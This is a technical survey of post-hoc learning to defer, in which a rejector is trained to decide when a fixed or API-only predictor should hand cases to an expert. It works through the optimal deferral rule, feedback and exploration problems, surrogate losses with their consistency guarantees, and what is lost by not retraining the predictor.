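# Learning to defer to experts from limited feedback when the predictor is fixed or reachable only through an API

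## What the rejector decides and what it can learn from

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning about systems in which a rule chooses, for each case, whether to use a predictor's answer or an expert's. The *predictor* is a trained model whose answer stands by default. The *expert* is whoever can answer instead, usually a person, such as a radiologist or a content moderator, but sometimes a larger and more expensive model. Experts make mistakes too. The *rejector* is the rule that either keeps the predictor's answer or defers, which makes the expert's answer the system's answer. Consulting the expert takes time or money, and the *deferral cost* expresses this in the same units as mistakes so that the two can be compared. A deferral cost of 0.05 means that twenty consultations are as bad as one error.

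Many methods train the predictor and the rejector together, so that the predictor can specialise in the cases the expert handles badly. Often this isn't feasible. Retraining a large model may cost too much, which is the reason *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) gives for leaving the predictor fixed. Or the model may belong to a company that only lets customers send queries and read answers through an API. In either case, only the rejector can be trained. This is called post-hoc, or two-stage, learning to defer.

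Classifiers that may decline to answer go back to Chow (1957, 1970). In Chow's work, every refusal carries the same fixed penalty, and the classifier should answer only when it is confident enough that its expected loss is below that penalty. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, pointed out that someone usually still has to decide the refused case, and that this person is better at some cases than at others. In their example, a melanoma detector that is poor at recognising non-pigmented melanomas passes them to a doctor who is even worse at it. The detector should have answered even though it was unsure. They named the problem learning to defer, and proved that the older problem is the special case in which the human has the same loss on every example.

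Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, then gave a training method for problems with any number of classes. It uses a surrogate loss, a smooth function that replaces the step-shaped count of errors, and they proved that minimising it leads to the optimal rule. Their model adapts to the expert, but when the predictor is fixed, neither it nor the expert adapts, so training can only improve the choice between them.

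### The optimal rule

Write $x$ for what the rejector can see of a case, $y$ for the truth, $h(x)$ for the predictor's answer, $m$ for the expert's answer and $c$ for the deferral cost. The rejector outputs $r(x)=1$ to defer and $r(x)=0$ to keep. If $\ell$ measures how bad an answer is, the quantity to minimise is

$$L(r)=\mathbb{E}\big[(1-r(x))\,\ell(h(x),y)+r(x)\,\ell(m,y)\big]+c\cdot\Pr[r(x)=1].$$

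Soen and colleagues write the objective this way, with the penalty for consulting the expert separate from the expert's own errors. Here $h$ is fixed, so the minimisation is only over $r$, whereas joint training would minimise over both.

The best $r$ follows in two steps. The objective is an average over cases, and the decision at one $x$ places no constraint on the decision at another, so it is enough to find the cheaper action at each $x$. Keeping has an expected loss of $\mathbb{E}[\ell(h(x),y)\mid x]$. Deferring has an expected loss of $\mathbb{E}[\ell(m,y)\mid x]+c$. The rejector should therefore defer exactly when

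$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(h(x),y)-\ell(m,y)\mid x\big]\ \ge\ c.$$

This is Chow's rule extended to an expert: defer when the predictor's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least the deferral cost. If the loss simply counts errors, the condition becomes

$$\Pr(m=y\mid x)-\Pr(h(x)=y\mid x)\ \ge\ c.$$

In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) derived this version for two fixed, pre-trained models, one of which takes more compute to run than the other. They require the gap to be strictly larger than $c$, which makes no difference because both actions have the same expected loss at a tie. Mozannar and Sontag's version has no deferral cost and assumes the best possible classifier instead of an arbitrary $h$.

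The rule uses the predictor's actual chance of being right on cases that look like $x$, which may differ from the confidence the model reports. It also allows for an expert who has information the rejector lacks. For example, a doctor may have talked to the patient. The rejector doesn't have access to that conversation, but it requires only the doctor's accuracy on cases with this $x$ when the doctor can use such conversations.

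In practice, an organisation may cap the share of cases it defers instead of setting a price per deferral, for example when its moderators can review only a tenth of the posts. Jitkrittum and colleagues note that, under mild conditions, every such cap corresponds to some value of $c$. A cap therefore changes the threshold but not the ranking, so the cases with the largest gap between expert and predictor are still deferred first.

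### An example with three kinds of case

Suppose cases come in types A, B and C, the rejector can tell them apart, and the deferral cost is 0.05.

| Type | Share of cases | Predictor right | Expert right | Expert minus predictor | Optimal action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 95% | 90% | −5 points | keep |
| B | 30% | 70% | 90% | +20 points | defer |
| C | 10% | 60% | 55% | −5 points | keep |

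Only type B clears the 5-point threshold. The next table compares this rule with alternatives. The last column adds the error rate and the consultation cost.

| Policy | Accuracy | Loss per case |
|---|---|---|
| Never defer | 84% | 0.160 |
| Always defer | 86.5% | 0.185 |
| Defer B | 90% | 0.115 |
| Defer C | 83.5% | 0.170 |
| Defer B and C | 89.5% | 0.125 |

Deferring B beats the predictor alone by 6 points and the expert alone by 3.5. Always deferring is more accurate than never deferring, but it is the worst option once the cost of consultations is included.

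Row C shows the problem with a common shortcut, which is to send the expert the cases on which the predictor is least confident. If the predictor's confidence tracks its accuracy, the least confident tenth is exactly type C. Deferring those cases lowers accuracy to 83.5 per cent, below what the predictor achieves alone, because both the predictor and the expert often err on them, the expert slightly more often. Deferring the same number of type B cases instead would have given an accuracy of 86 per cent.

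Jitkrittum and colleagues showed that the shortcut is safe only when ranking cases by the predictor's chance of being right gives the same order as ranking them by the gap between predictor and expert. That holds if the expert is equally good at everything. If the expert were right on 90 per cent of every type, for example, C would be the first type to defer. The shortcut fails when the expert is a specialist, as the one here is. It can also fail when some labels are close to random, because the predictor's confidence on those cases is low but no expert can do better than chance.

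Each time the rejector departs from the optimal rule, it loses the distance between the gap and $c$ for that case. A rejector that defers C and keeps B makes both possible mistakes. Keeping B loses a net 0.15 on 30 per cent of cases, and deferring C loses 0.10 on 10 per cent. Together these losses average 0.055 per case, which is the difference between the two rows of the table. An error in estimating the expert therefore does harm only if it pushes a case across the threshold.

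### Access and feedback

The optimal rule compares the predictor's chance of being right with the expert's. In the example both are given, but a real rejector has to estimate them. How well it can do so depends on its access to the predictor and on what the training data show about the results of each action. The last column of the table lists what is unavailable. For feedback, this is the side of the comparison that is not observed.

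| Scale | Level | What the learner has | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Retraining | Control of the predictor's parameters | Nothing; joint training is possible |
| Access | Internal features | The model's internal representation of each input | Any way to change where the predictor errs |
| Access | Scores | An answer and a number expressing confidence | The features behind that number |
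| Access | Answers only | An answer | A ready-made measure of confidence |
| Feedback | Full | The truth, the predictor's answer and every expert's answer, for every case | Neither side |
| Feedback | Expert answers on some cases | The truth and the predictor's answer for every case, the expert's answer for some | The expert's side on all other cases |
| Feedback | Logged outcomes | Past human decisions and what came of them | The predictor's side wherever it would have acted differently from the human |
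| Feedback | Chosen action only | The result of keeping or the result of deferring, never both | The expert's side on kept cases, the predictor's side on deferred ones |
| Feedback | Truth only after deferral | The truth for deferred cases, nothing for kept ones | Both sides on kept cases; only the predictor's, if one assumes that the expert is always right |

Access to the predictor limits how finely the rejector can distinguish cases. Suppose the rejector receives only a score, and the score is the same for types B and C. It must then treat them as one group, which makes up 40 per cent of all cases. The predictor is right on 67.5 per cent of this group and the expert on about 81 per cent. Deferring the whole group is the right decision given only the score, and it gives 89.5 per cent accuracy instead of 90. The loss is small because C is rare.

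Simple methods need only a score from the predictor. Madras and colleagues include one that works on an existing yes-or-no classifier. It defers when the score falls between two chosen thresholds and otherwise lets the classifier answer. If the predictor returns only answers, one has to construct a score. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, base theirs on agreement among repeated answers. They ask a language model the same question several times, group the equivalent answers, take the answer from the largest group and use that group's size as a confidence level. A model can repeat the same wrong answer, so their system still has to learn how often each level of agreement goes with a correct answer.

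The standard assumption in the field is full feedback, meaning that both the predictor's and the expert's answers are available for every training case. Mozannar and Sontag train on triples of input, true label and expert's answer, and anyone who can query the predictor can add its answer. This is expensive because the expert has to answer the whole training set. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) tries to limit the cost of expert queries during training, which leaves the expert's answer unobserved on cases where the expert wasn't queried.

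Historical records are limited in a different way, because they contain outcomes only for the choices humans made. *Human-AI Collaboration with Bandit Feedback* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2021) uses records of this kind. For example, a court learns whether a prisoner is rearrested only if a judge released the prisoner. The records therefore show the result of the predictor's choice only when it matches the human's. Estimating the missing results requires importance weighting, which uses observed outcomes to stand in for missing ones, and some assumptions about why the humans chose as they did.

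The remaining levels of feedback arise when the system is already running. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that finds out only whether the action it took was correct. If it answers by itself and is wrong, it isn't told the right answer. If it defers, it finds out whether the expert it chose was right. Researchers call this *bandit feedback*, after a gambler at a row of slot machines who sees only the payout of the machine just played. *Online Decision Deferral under Budget Constraints* (2024) treats the choice between a fixed model and a human as a choice between two such machines.

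In some settings, the rejector doesn't find out whether an answer it kept was correct. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, model a platform that learns how harmful a post is only if a human reviews it. Saketos and colleagues make the same assumption about a language model's answers. Both papers assume the human is always right, so the rejector only has to learn how reliable the predictor is.

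Access and feedback also interact. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) considers how to evaluate a finished system on cases with known labels when the human has answered only the deferred ones. A development team can also run the predictor on the deferred cases and compare its answers with the human's. An outside auditor may receive the predictor's answers only for the cases it kept, so no case has an answer from both. The auditor can then estimate the difference between human and model only at the deferral threshold, by comparing cases just below it with cases just above it.

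### Why the rejector has to consult the expert to learn about the expert

Under bandit feedback, a rejector can make a mistake that more data will never correct. In the example, suppose the estimates for A and C are correct, but the rejector starts with an estimate that the expert is right on 70 per cent of type B. The predictor is also right on 70 per cent, so deferring appears to add a penalty of 0.05 with no benefit, and the rejector keeps every B. The kept cases provide evidence about the predictor but not the expert, so the estimate for the expert stays at 70 per cent when the true figure is 90. This results in 600 avoidable errors in every ten thousand cases, or 450 after subtracting the penalty for the consultations that would have prevented them.

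The solution is *exploration*, which means sometimes taking an action that currently looks worse in order to see its result. In Dang and colleagues' method, the learner ignores its estimates with a small probability, called the exploration rate, and picks at random among all available actions, so every action keeps some chance of being tried. With two actions, keep and defer, and a rate of 10 per cent, the rejector defers at least 5 per cent of the cases of each type. Over ten thousand cases that makes about 150 consultations on type B, enough to estimate the expert's accuracy to within two or three percentage points. This is more than precise enough to show that the expert is above 75 per cent. The roughly 350 unnecessary consultations on A and C add a loss equivalent to 35 errors, partly offset by the gain on the B cases that went to the expert. That loss is small compared with 450, though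 it would be harder to justify if the expert had turned out to be no better than the first guess.

When the truth appears only after deferral, a rejector can get stuck overestimating the predictor's accuracy. Suppose the first three type B cases go to the expert and the predictor happens to have been right on all three, which has a chance of about one in three. A rejector that relies on this record alone estimates the predictor's accuracy at 100 per cent and stops deferring type B cases. With bandit feedback, the predictor's errors on kept cases would soon correct the estimate. Here kept cases produce no labels, so the rejector stops getting the data that could correct it. Saketos and colleagues deal with this by using a deliberately low estimate of the predictor's accuracy, which starts at zero and rises as reviewed cases accumulate. Their system defers more in the beginning, when it has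 little data, and accounts for how each extra deferral lengthens the expert's queue.

Deferring at random is not always acceptable, however. Palomba and colleagues call it impractical for deferring systems. In a hospital, for example, it would mean sending some patients to the predictor or the expert, whichever currently looks worse. Without random deferral, a rejector with a fixed threshold gives no information about how the expert would do on cases far below the threshold.

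Exploration sometimes has to continue even after the estimates are good. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, keep the optimal rule but let the expert's chance of being right change over time. They cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) fell from 82.74 per cent in the early morning to 71.70 per cent in the late morning. Their rejector takes the expert's recent results as an input, but once deployed it gets those results only for deferred cases. Between deferrals the system carries the last observed result forward, so if a radiologist recovers after a break, the rejector's input can't reflect this until another case is deferred to her.

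## Training a rejector for a fixed text model when all labels are known

If every training case shows whether the predictor was right, the rejector can learn from a fixed set of examples, as any classifier does, without exploring. *Learning to Reject with a Fixed Predictor* (Mohri, Andor and colleagues, 2024) does this for a language model that performs decontextualization. The model takes a sentence from a passage and edits it so that it makes sense alone and keeps its meaning. A wrong edit misrepresents the author, so it is better to withhold a doubtful rewrite than to publish it.

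The predictor was mT5 XXL, a text model from 2020, already fine-tuned for the task. Leaving it unchanged avoided expense and also meant that people had to judge its outputs only once. Their judgement was needed because a sentence has many correct rewrites and the training data contain only one of them. Joint training would have kept changing the predictor's outputs, so people would have had to keep judging new ones. However, judgements collected for a fixed predictor apply only to that predictor.

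Mohri and colleagues judged 2,000 rewrites of Wikipedia sentences themselves, and some took several minutes each. They marked 1,019 as correct and 220 as wrong. They labelled the other 761 "title", meaning that the added information appeared only in the page's title or subtitle. In one, the model inserted the first name "Goldie" before "Taylor" because the page was about Goldie Taylor. That is probably right, but the paragraph could have been about a relative. They counted the "title" cases as correct, which gives the predictor an error rate of 11 per cent. In an application where such guesses are unacceptable, the error rate would be 49 per cent.

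### A loss with the threshold built in

Let $s(x)$ be the rejector's score. The system releases the rewrite if the score is positive and withholds it otherwise. Let $a=1$ if the rewrite is acceptable and $a=-1$ if it isn't. The loss is 1 for releasing an unacceptable rewrite, $c$ for withholding any rewrite, and 0 for releasing an acceptable one. The best rule is to release the rewrite when its probability of being acceptable, $\eta(x)$, exceeds $1-c$.

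This loss is a step function. A small change in the rejector's parameters usually leaves it exactly where it was, so gradient-based training gets no direction from it. Mohri and colleagues minimise a smooth surrogate instead:

$$e^{\frac{\alpha}{2}(s(x)-a)}+c\,e^{-\beta s(x)}.$$

The first term rises with the score and is $e^{\alpha}$ times larger for a bad rewrite than for a good one, so it penalises releasing bad rewrites. The second term falls with the score and penalises withholding. The sum is never below the true loss.

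The parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ have to match. Setting the derivative of the expected surrogate to zero shows that the best score at $x$ is positive exactly when

$$\eta(x)\,e^{-\alpha/2}+(1-\eta(x))\,e^{\alpha/2}<\frac{2\beta c}{\alpha}.$$

The left side falls as $\eta(x)$ rises. For the sign to change at $\eta(x)=1-c$, where the decision that minimizes the true loss changes from withholding to releasing, the right side must equal $c\,e^{\alpha/2}+(1-c)\,e^{-\alpha/2}$. With $c=0.05$ and $\alpha=2$, this gives $\beta\approx 9.7$. With $\beta=1$ instead, the right side would be 0.05. The left side never falls below 0.37, so a perfectly trained rejector would withhold every rewrite, including those certain to be correct.

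When the parameters match, the excess true loss (the amount above the lowest achievable) is at most a constant times the square root of the excess surrogate loss. The constant is about 1.9 for the values above. A rejector that withholds everything has a true loss of only 0.05 per case, so the bound is informative only when the surrogate loss is within about 0.0007 of its minimum. The theorem justifies minimising the surrogate loss, but it doesn't predict how well a rejector trained on 1,500 examples will do.

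### What the rejector achieved

To produce the score, the researchers fine-tuned a second large text model, T5 1.1 XXL, to output "yes" or "no" given the passage and the rewrite. The score is the probability of "yes" minus one half. This rejector uses only text, so it would also work with a predictor that returns only answers. They trained on 1,500 examples, tested on the other 500, and repeated this over four splits.

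One baseline was a threshold on the probability that mT5 assigned to its own output. The other was the same T5 model trained with cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, with a threshold then fitted to its score. The table compares them at error rates near 5 per cent, about half the predictor's own error rate. Coverage is the share of rewrites released.

| Method | Error rate among released rewrites | Coverage |
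|---|---|---|
| Threshold on mT5's own probability | 5.8% | 40.5% |
| Cross-entropy rejector with threshold | 5.1% | 64.4% |
| Surrogate loss, $c=0.05$ | 5.1% | 88.1% |
| Surrogate loss, $c=0.07$ | 5.5% | 90.6% |
| Theoretical limit | 5.0% | 93.6% |

The limit is the coverage of an ideal rejector that releases every good rewrite and just enough bad ones to use up the permitted error rate. Mohri and colleagues report that when the error rate halves, coverage is about 25 percentage points higher than with cross-entropy and about 3 points below the limit. Their text pairs the 90.6 per cent coverage with an error rate of 5.1 per cent, but their table gives 5.5 per cent in that row. At 5.1 per cent, the gain is still about 24 points, but the distance from the limit is closer to 6 points than 3.

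In a test set of 500 rewrites, about 55 are bad. The rejector with $c=0.07$ withholds 47 rewrites, of which about 30 are bad. The cross-entropy rejector withholds 178, of which about 39 are bad, so it discards roughly 140 good rewrites, compared with 17 for the first rejector.

It is harder to tell which feature of the new loss produced the gain. Mohri and colleagues note that the true loss is equivalent to ordinary classification with different penalties for the two kinds of mistake, so the natural baseline is cross-entropy with reweighted classes. They tested that baseline only on two small image datasets, where the surrogate generally did better, and left it out of the text experiment because of the compute required. Some of the 24 points may therefore come simply from using $c$ during training.

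### Adding the expert

These methods learn when to reject but do not model an expert. Withholding a rewrite incurs a loss of $c$ no matter who handles it next or how well they do it. In the example with types A, B and C, such a rejector would always withhold C before B, which is the wrong order.

Mao, Mohri and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Stage Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, designed a surrogate for a fixed predictor that includes the expert's errors. For one expert and the logistic loss, with a positive score still meaning "keep", it is

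$$\mathbf 1[h(x)=y]\,\log\!\big(1+e^{-s(x)}\big)+\big(\mathbf 1[m=y]-c\big)\,\log\!\big(1+e^{s(x)}\big),$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The first term is present only when the predictor is right, and it shrinks as the score rises, so it pushes towards keeping. The second pushes towards deferring when the expert is right, with slightly less force because of the fee $c$. If both are right, the two pushes nearly cancel and the fee tips the balance towards keeping. With several experts, each gets a score and a term of its own.

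Averaging over cases with the same $x$ replaces the two weights with $A=\Pr(h(x)=y\mid x)$ and $B=\Pr(m=y\mid x)-c$. If $B$ is positive, the minimum is at $s(x)=\log(A/B)$, which is negative exactly when $B$ exceeds $A$, as the optimal rule requires. The loss uses only whether each answer was right, so training doesn't need the predictor's scores. Mao and colleagues also give a version that compares the experts' scores with the predictor's highest score, which requires access to that score.

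The second weight equals $-c$ when the expert is wrong, so the rejector can lower its loss on that example without limit by raising the score. The theorem rules this out by assuming that the total cost of a consultation is less than 1, even when the expert errs. Adding $c$ to both weights keeps them from going negative and doesn't change the optimal decision, but the theorem as stated doesn't cover that variant.

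### What consistency guarantees

A surrogate is *consistent* if driving it to its minimum also drives the true deferral loss to its minimum. The classical version, Bayes-consistency, lets the rejector be any function at all and promises nothing about one that comes close to the minimum without reaching it. Mao and colleagues prove an *H-consistency bound*, where H is the family of functions that training can produce. If the family contains functions good enough to reach the lowest possible surrogate loss, the bound for the logistic loss has the form

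$$\text{excess deferral loss}\ \le\ \sqrt{2\varepsilon_1}+K\sqrt{\varepsilon_2}.$$

Here $\varepsilon_1$ is the gap between the predictor's training loss and its minimum, $\varepsilon_2$ is the same gap for the rejector, and $K$ depends on the range of consultation costs. Because the predictor is already trained, $\varepsilon_1$ is fixed, and training the rejector can reduce only $\varepsilon_2$. The bound is on the distance to the best possible pair of predictor and rejector, so with a poor predictor it stays loose even if the rejector is perfect.

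If the family of functions is too restricted, the bound includes another term, the minimizability gap. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) defines this gap as the difference between the best average loss that a single function in the family can achieve and the average loss if the best function could be chosen separately for each input. More data doesn't reduce the gap. The bound also concerns loss over the whole population, so sampling error is additional, and the bound no longer applies if the population is different at deployment.

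Ideally, training would also find a rejector that makes no mistakes whenever the family contains one. In 2023, Mao and colleagues proved this only for constant consultation costs, which ignore whether the expert is right. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2025) gives losses that have this property and the other two guarantees when there are two "experts". The paper counts the fixed predictor as an expert, so this is the ordinary case of a predictor and one expert. With more experts, the proof needs further assumptions.

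The experiments in the 2023 paper are small. A tiny network classified images, and larger networks with 10, 16 and 28 layers served as experts. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, accuracy without fees rose from 70.56 per cent for the predictor alone to 72.63 with one expert and 77.68 with three. With fees of 0.30 to 0.34 per consultation, accuracy with three experts reached only 72.42. The results table doesn't list the experts' own accuracies, so we can't tell whether sending every image to the strongest expert would have done as well without fees.

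### When the predictor's confidence is enough

Setting a threshold on the predictor's confidence takes hardly any labelled data, unlike learning a rejector. A threshold is enough when ranking cases from most to least confident also ranks them from the smallest to the largest gap between the expert's accuracy and the predictor's. This can hold even when the expert's accuracy varies. Suppose the predictor is right on 90, 70 and 50 per cent of three kinds of case, and the expert on 95, 85 and 75. Both do worse on the same cases, but the expert's accuracy falls more slowly, so the gap widens from 5 to 15 to 25 points. An expert that is a larger model of the same type as the predictor may well behave like this, which would help explain why Jitkrittum and colleagues found that thresholds often do remarkably well in practice.

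They identify a third situation in which thresholds fail, besides specialist experts and near-random labels. This is distribution shift, where deployed cases differ from the training cases. A threshold can then fail even if the expert is perfect. Ranking cases by true accuracy would still be right, but the confidence score no longer reflects that ranking. For example, a model can be highly confident about a kind of input it has never seen.

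For these situations, Jitkrittum and colleagues train a small model $g(x)$ to estimate the gap, and the system defers when $g(x)>c$. The simplest training target is 1 if only the expert was right, $-1$ if only the predictor was, and 0 otherwise. A second target is the difference between the two models' probabilities for the true label. A third is the expert's highest probability minus the predictor's. It needs no true labels, but it depends on the expert's confidence being accurate. Only the first target is available when the expert gives no probabilities, as with a doctor who gives only a diagnosis.

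Another approach is to improve the estimate of the predictor's expected loss. *Calibrating Conditional Risk* (Vasilyev, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates a fixed classifier's expected loss on each input, either by regression on its past losses or by training a separate model of the label probabilities and calculating the loss from those. On CIFAR-10, for a weak classifier with an average loss of 1.30, the best regression's estimates differed from the observed losses by 1.09 on average, and the best probability model's by 0.28. However, that probability model came from a much stronger network than the classifier, and anyone who had such a network could use it as the predictor instead. Probabilities from a network as weak as the classifier gave an average error of 0.96, only slightly better than the best regression.

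### Comparing where each model does well

The density-ratio losses of Soen and colleagues start from the data distribution $P$ instead of individual comparisons. Imagine reweighting the cases so that those the predictor handles well count for more. The predictor's *ideal distribution* $Q$ is the reweighting that minimises

$$\mathbb E_Q[\text{loss of the predictor}]+\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P),$$

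where the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far $Q$ departs from the real data and the temperature $\gamma$ sets the price of departing. The solution multiplies the density at each $x$ by $e^{-L_h(x)/\gamma}$, up to a constant, where $L_h(x)$ is the predictor's expected loss there. The expert has an ideal distribution $Q^{(e)}$ of its own, with $L_m(x)$ in place of $L_h(x)$. Dividing one by the other cancels $P$:

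$$\frac{Q(x)}{Q^{(e)}(x)}\ \propto\ e^{-(L_h(x)-L_m(x))/\gamma}.$$

The ratio is low where the predictor's loss is much higher than the expert's, so deferring when the ratio falls below a suitable threshold reproduces the optimal rule.

This version can't be trained directly, because it needs the expected loss at each $x$ and most datasets have only one label per input. Soen and colleagues replace it with a *joint* version that reweights input-label pairs. Training then becomes a classification problem in which each case appears twice, once with the label "predictor" and weight $e^{-\ell(h(x),y)/\gamma}$, and once with the label "expert" and weight $e^{-\ell(m,y)/\gamma}$. If the loss counts errors and $\gamma=0.5$, a right answer has weight 1 and a wrong one about 0.14. The classifier's score is high where the predictor does well relative to the expert, and computing it for a new case doesn't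 require asking the expert.

The method is closer to Mao and colleagues' than its derivation makes it look. As $\gamma$ approaches zero, so does the weight of a wrong answer, and with the logistic loss the objective becomes theirs with the fee set to zero.

This approach is practical because one trained score can serve many deferral rates. To defer a tenth of cases, an organisation scores a validation set and sets the threshold so that a tenth of the scores fall below it. To defer a fifth, it only has to move the threshold. The gap estimates of Jitkrittum and colleagues can be reused in the same way, whereas Mohri and colleagues trained a separate rejector for each of seven values of $c$.

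The joint version can defer cases in the wrong order, though. Suppose the predictor is right on 20 per cent of one group and the expert on 40 per cent, while on a second group they are right on 60 and 90 per cent. The second group should go to the expert first because its gap is larger. With errors counted and $\gamma=0.5$ for both models, the ratio is about 0.64 for the first group and 0.72 for the second, so the joint version defers the first group before the second. This fits the paper's theory. Soen and colleagues prove exact consistency at a given deferral cost for a loss that counts errors, but any cost above zero requires different temperatures for the predictor and expert, and changing a temperature means retraining.

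Their main experiments nevertheless use equal temperatures of 0.5 and move only the threshold. The predictors and experts were image classifiers with between 8 and 56 layers, and the rejector was a small network that read the predictor's output probabilities. The researchers damaged the training data for the classifiers in three ways:

- They randomly flipped the labels of the first 10 classes.
- They kept 500 examples for each of the first 25 classes and only 50 for each of the others.
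- They made the expert a specialist by training it on just 20 per cent of the examples outside its speciality.

Over 11 runs on CIFAR-100 and medical image datasets, all methods performed about equally on clean data. On damaged data, the density-ratio losses usually ranked first or second. The confidence threshold and Mao and colleagues' loss both did very badly on skin images with a specialist expert. On tissue images, Mao and colleagues' loss did well when the system deferred less than about 30 per cent of cases, but clearly worse when it deferred more. The test itself may explain some of this, because that loss is designed for one fixed cost and the comparison covered all deferral rates.

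The closest competitor was regression on who was right, the first of the three targets above. It beat the density-ratio losses on CIFAR-100 with unequal classes and on the skin images with a specialist, though its results on the skin images varied more between runs. It failed on tissue images with a specialist, which Soen and colleagues attribute to a tendency to overfit. One of their own two variants also lost accuracy there and varied more between runs.

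In all these tests, the researchers trained the rejector on clean, fully labelled data that they had held out. The results therefore show how well the methods work with damaged classifiers, but not how well they would work if the rejector's training labels were also wrong.

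## What is lost when the predictor cannot be retrained

With a fixed predictor, a rejector can only choose between two given answers. Even if it chooses as well as possible, three things limit the result: errors that the predictor and the expert share, information that the rejector lacks, and a predictor whose strengths duplicate the expert's. Joint training can reduce shared errors and duplicated strengths because it can change where the predictor errs, but it doesn't give the rejector more information.

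### Shared errors

If the predictor and the expert are both wrong on a case, the system is wrong whether or not it defers, so its accuracy can't exceed the share of cases that at least one of them gets right. *Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts* (2025) uses the same fact to simplify training. With a single expert and no penalty for deferring, the rejector's decision doesn't change the loss on cases that both get right or both get wrong. One can drop those cases and train an ordinary classifier on the rest to predict which of the two is right.

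This ceiling depends on how much the predictor's and the expert's errors overlap, as well as on their accuracies. In the example with types A, B and C, the predictor is right on 84 per cent of cases and the expert on 86.5 per cent. At least one of them is right on 90 per cent of cases if their errors overlap as much as possible within each type, 97 per cent if the errors are independent within each type, and 100 per cent if they never coincide. The ceiling assumes that the system uses the expert's answer unchanged. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that instead learns to correct the answers it requests.

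### Information the rejector lacks

The optimal rule reaches 90 per cent in that example regardless of how the errors overlap. With independent errors, this is 7 points below the ceiling, because the rejector receives only the type as input and so defers every type B case, including the 7 per cent of them that the predictor would get right and the expert gets wrong. To do better, it would need an input that distinguishes those cases. Mozannar and Sontag note that the expert may have such information when privacy concerns keep it from the learner.

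The ceiling on accuracy, reached by picking a correct answer whenever one is available, can be a poor guide to what deferral will achieve. In *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026), one test uses five models as experts to classify forest cover types. The ceiling was 9.8 points above the best single model. The paper's proposed system reached 93.4 per cent, slightly less than the 94.1 per cent its own classifier achieved without deferring.

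### Strengths that duplicate the expert's

Suppose cases fall into two equally common groups, deferral carries no penalty, and the rejector's only input is the group a case belongs to. The table gives accuracies in per cent for an expert and two possible predictors.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Alone | With ideal deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 90 | 65 | 77.5 | |
| Predictor P1 | 90 | 60 | 75 | 77.5 |
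| Predictor P2 | 65 | 80 | 72.5 | 85 |

P1 is more accurate than P2 on average, so training for average accuracy would select it. But P1 is strong on group 1, where the expert is also strong, and less accurate than the expert on group 2. The best system with P1 is therefore no more accurate than the expert alone. P2 complements the expert better, because a system with P2 can defer group 1 to the expert, predict group 2 itself and get 85 per cent right overall. If P1 is frozen, no rejector can close the 7.5-point gap, because on group 2 it can choose only between P1's 60 per cent accuracy and the expert's 65 per cent.

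P1 still saves consultations, since the system can handle group 1 itself without losing accuracy. This matters once deferral has a cost. With P2, the system has to consult the expert on half of all cases to benefit from P2's specialisation. At a deferral cost of 0.05, its loss per case is 0.175, compared with 0.25 with P1. At a cost of 0.20, both losses are 0.25, and above that P1 is better. P1 is also better whenever the expert is unavailable.

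The example assumes that no available predictor scores 90 per cent on group 1 and 80 per cent on group 2. Such a predictor would be right on 85 per cent of cases without the expert, so ordinary training would select it over both P1 and P2, and joint training would add nothing. The loss arises when the available models are too simple to do well on all cases, so that improving on some means doing worse on others.

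Mozannar and Sontag describe a case like this with linear classifiers, which split the inputs with a flat boundary. The inputs form two groups. The expert is perfect on the larger group, where no flat boundary separates the classes, while a flat boundary does well on the smaller group. A classifier trained alone compromises between the groups and is likely to separate the classes in neither. The best pair of classifier and deferral rule gives the larger group to the expert and fits the classifier to the smaller one.

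### A bound on the loss

Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, bounded the difference between separate and joint training. Separate training first picks the predictor $\hat h$ with the lowest average error, then the best rejector $\hat r$ for that predictor. Joint training picks the pair $(h^*,r^*)$ with the lowest system error. Both choose from the same predictor family $\mathcal H$ and rejector family $\mathcal R$.

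The bound uses the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of yes-or-no rules is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the family contains a rule for every possible labelling. Write $d_H$ and $d_R$ for the VC dimensions of the two families, and let

$$\Delta=\inf_{\mathcal H,\mathcal R}\ \sup_{P}\ \big[L(\hat h,\hat r)-L(h^*,r^*)\big],$$

where $P$ covers the distribution of cases and the expert's behaviour. This is the worst-case loss from separate training, for the most favourable families with the given dimensions. The theorem puts it between two limits:

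$$\frac{1}{d_H+1}\ \le\ \Delta\ \le\ \frac{d_R}{d_H}.$$

The theorem assumes two classes, no deferral cost, and exact minimisation of the number of errors on the true distribution. With $d_H=1000$ and $d_R=10$, the loss is between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. If the predictor and rejector are equally flexible, as when both are linear rules on the same inputs, the upper limit is 100 percentage points and so doesn't constrain the loss.

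The definition of $\Delta$ guarantees the upper limit only for the most favourable families with these dimensions, although Charusaie and colleagues read it as applying to any of them. Flexibility can reduce the loss only if it applies to inputs that occur. A family could be extremely flexible on inputs that never occur and still offer only P1 and P2 on those that do. Its VC dimension would be large, but separate training would still lose 7.5 points.

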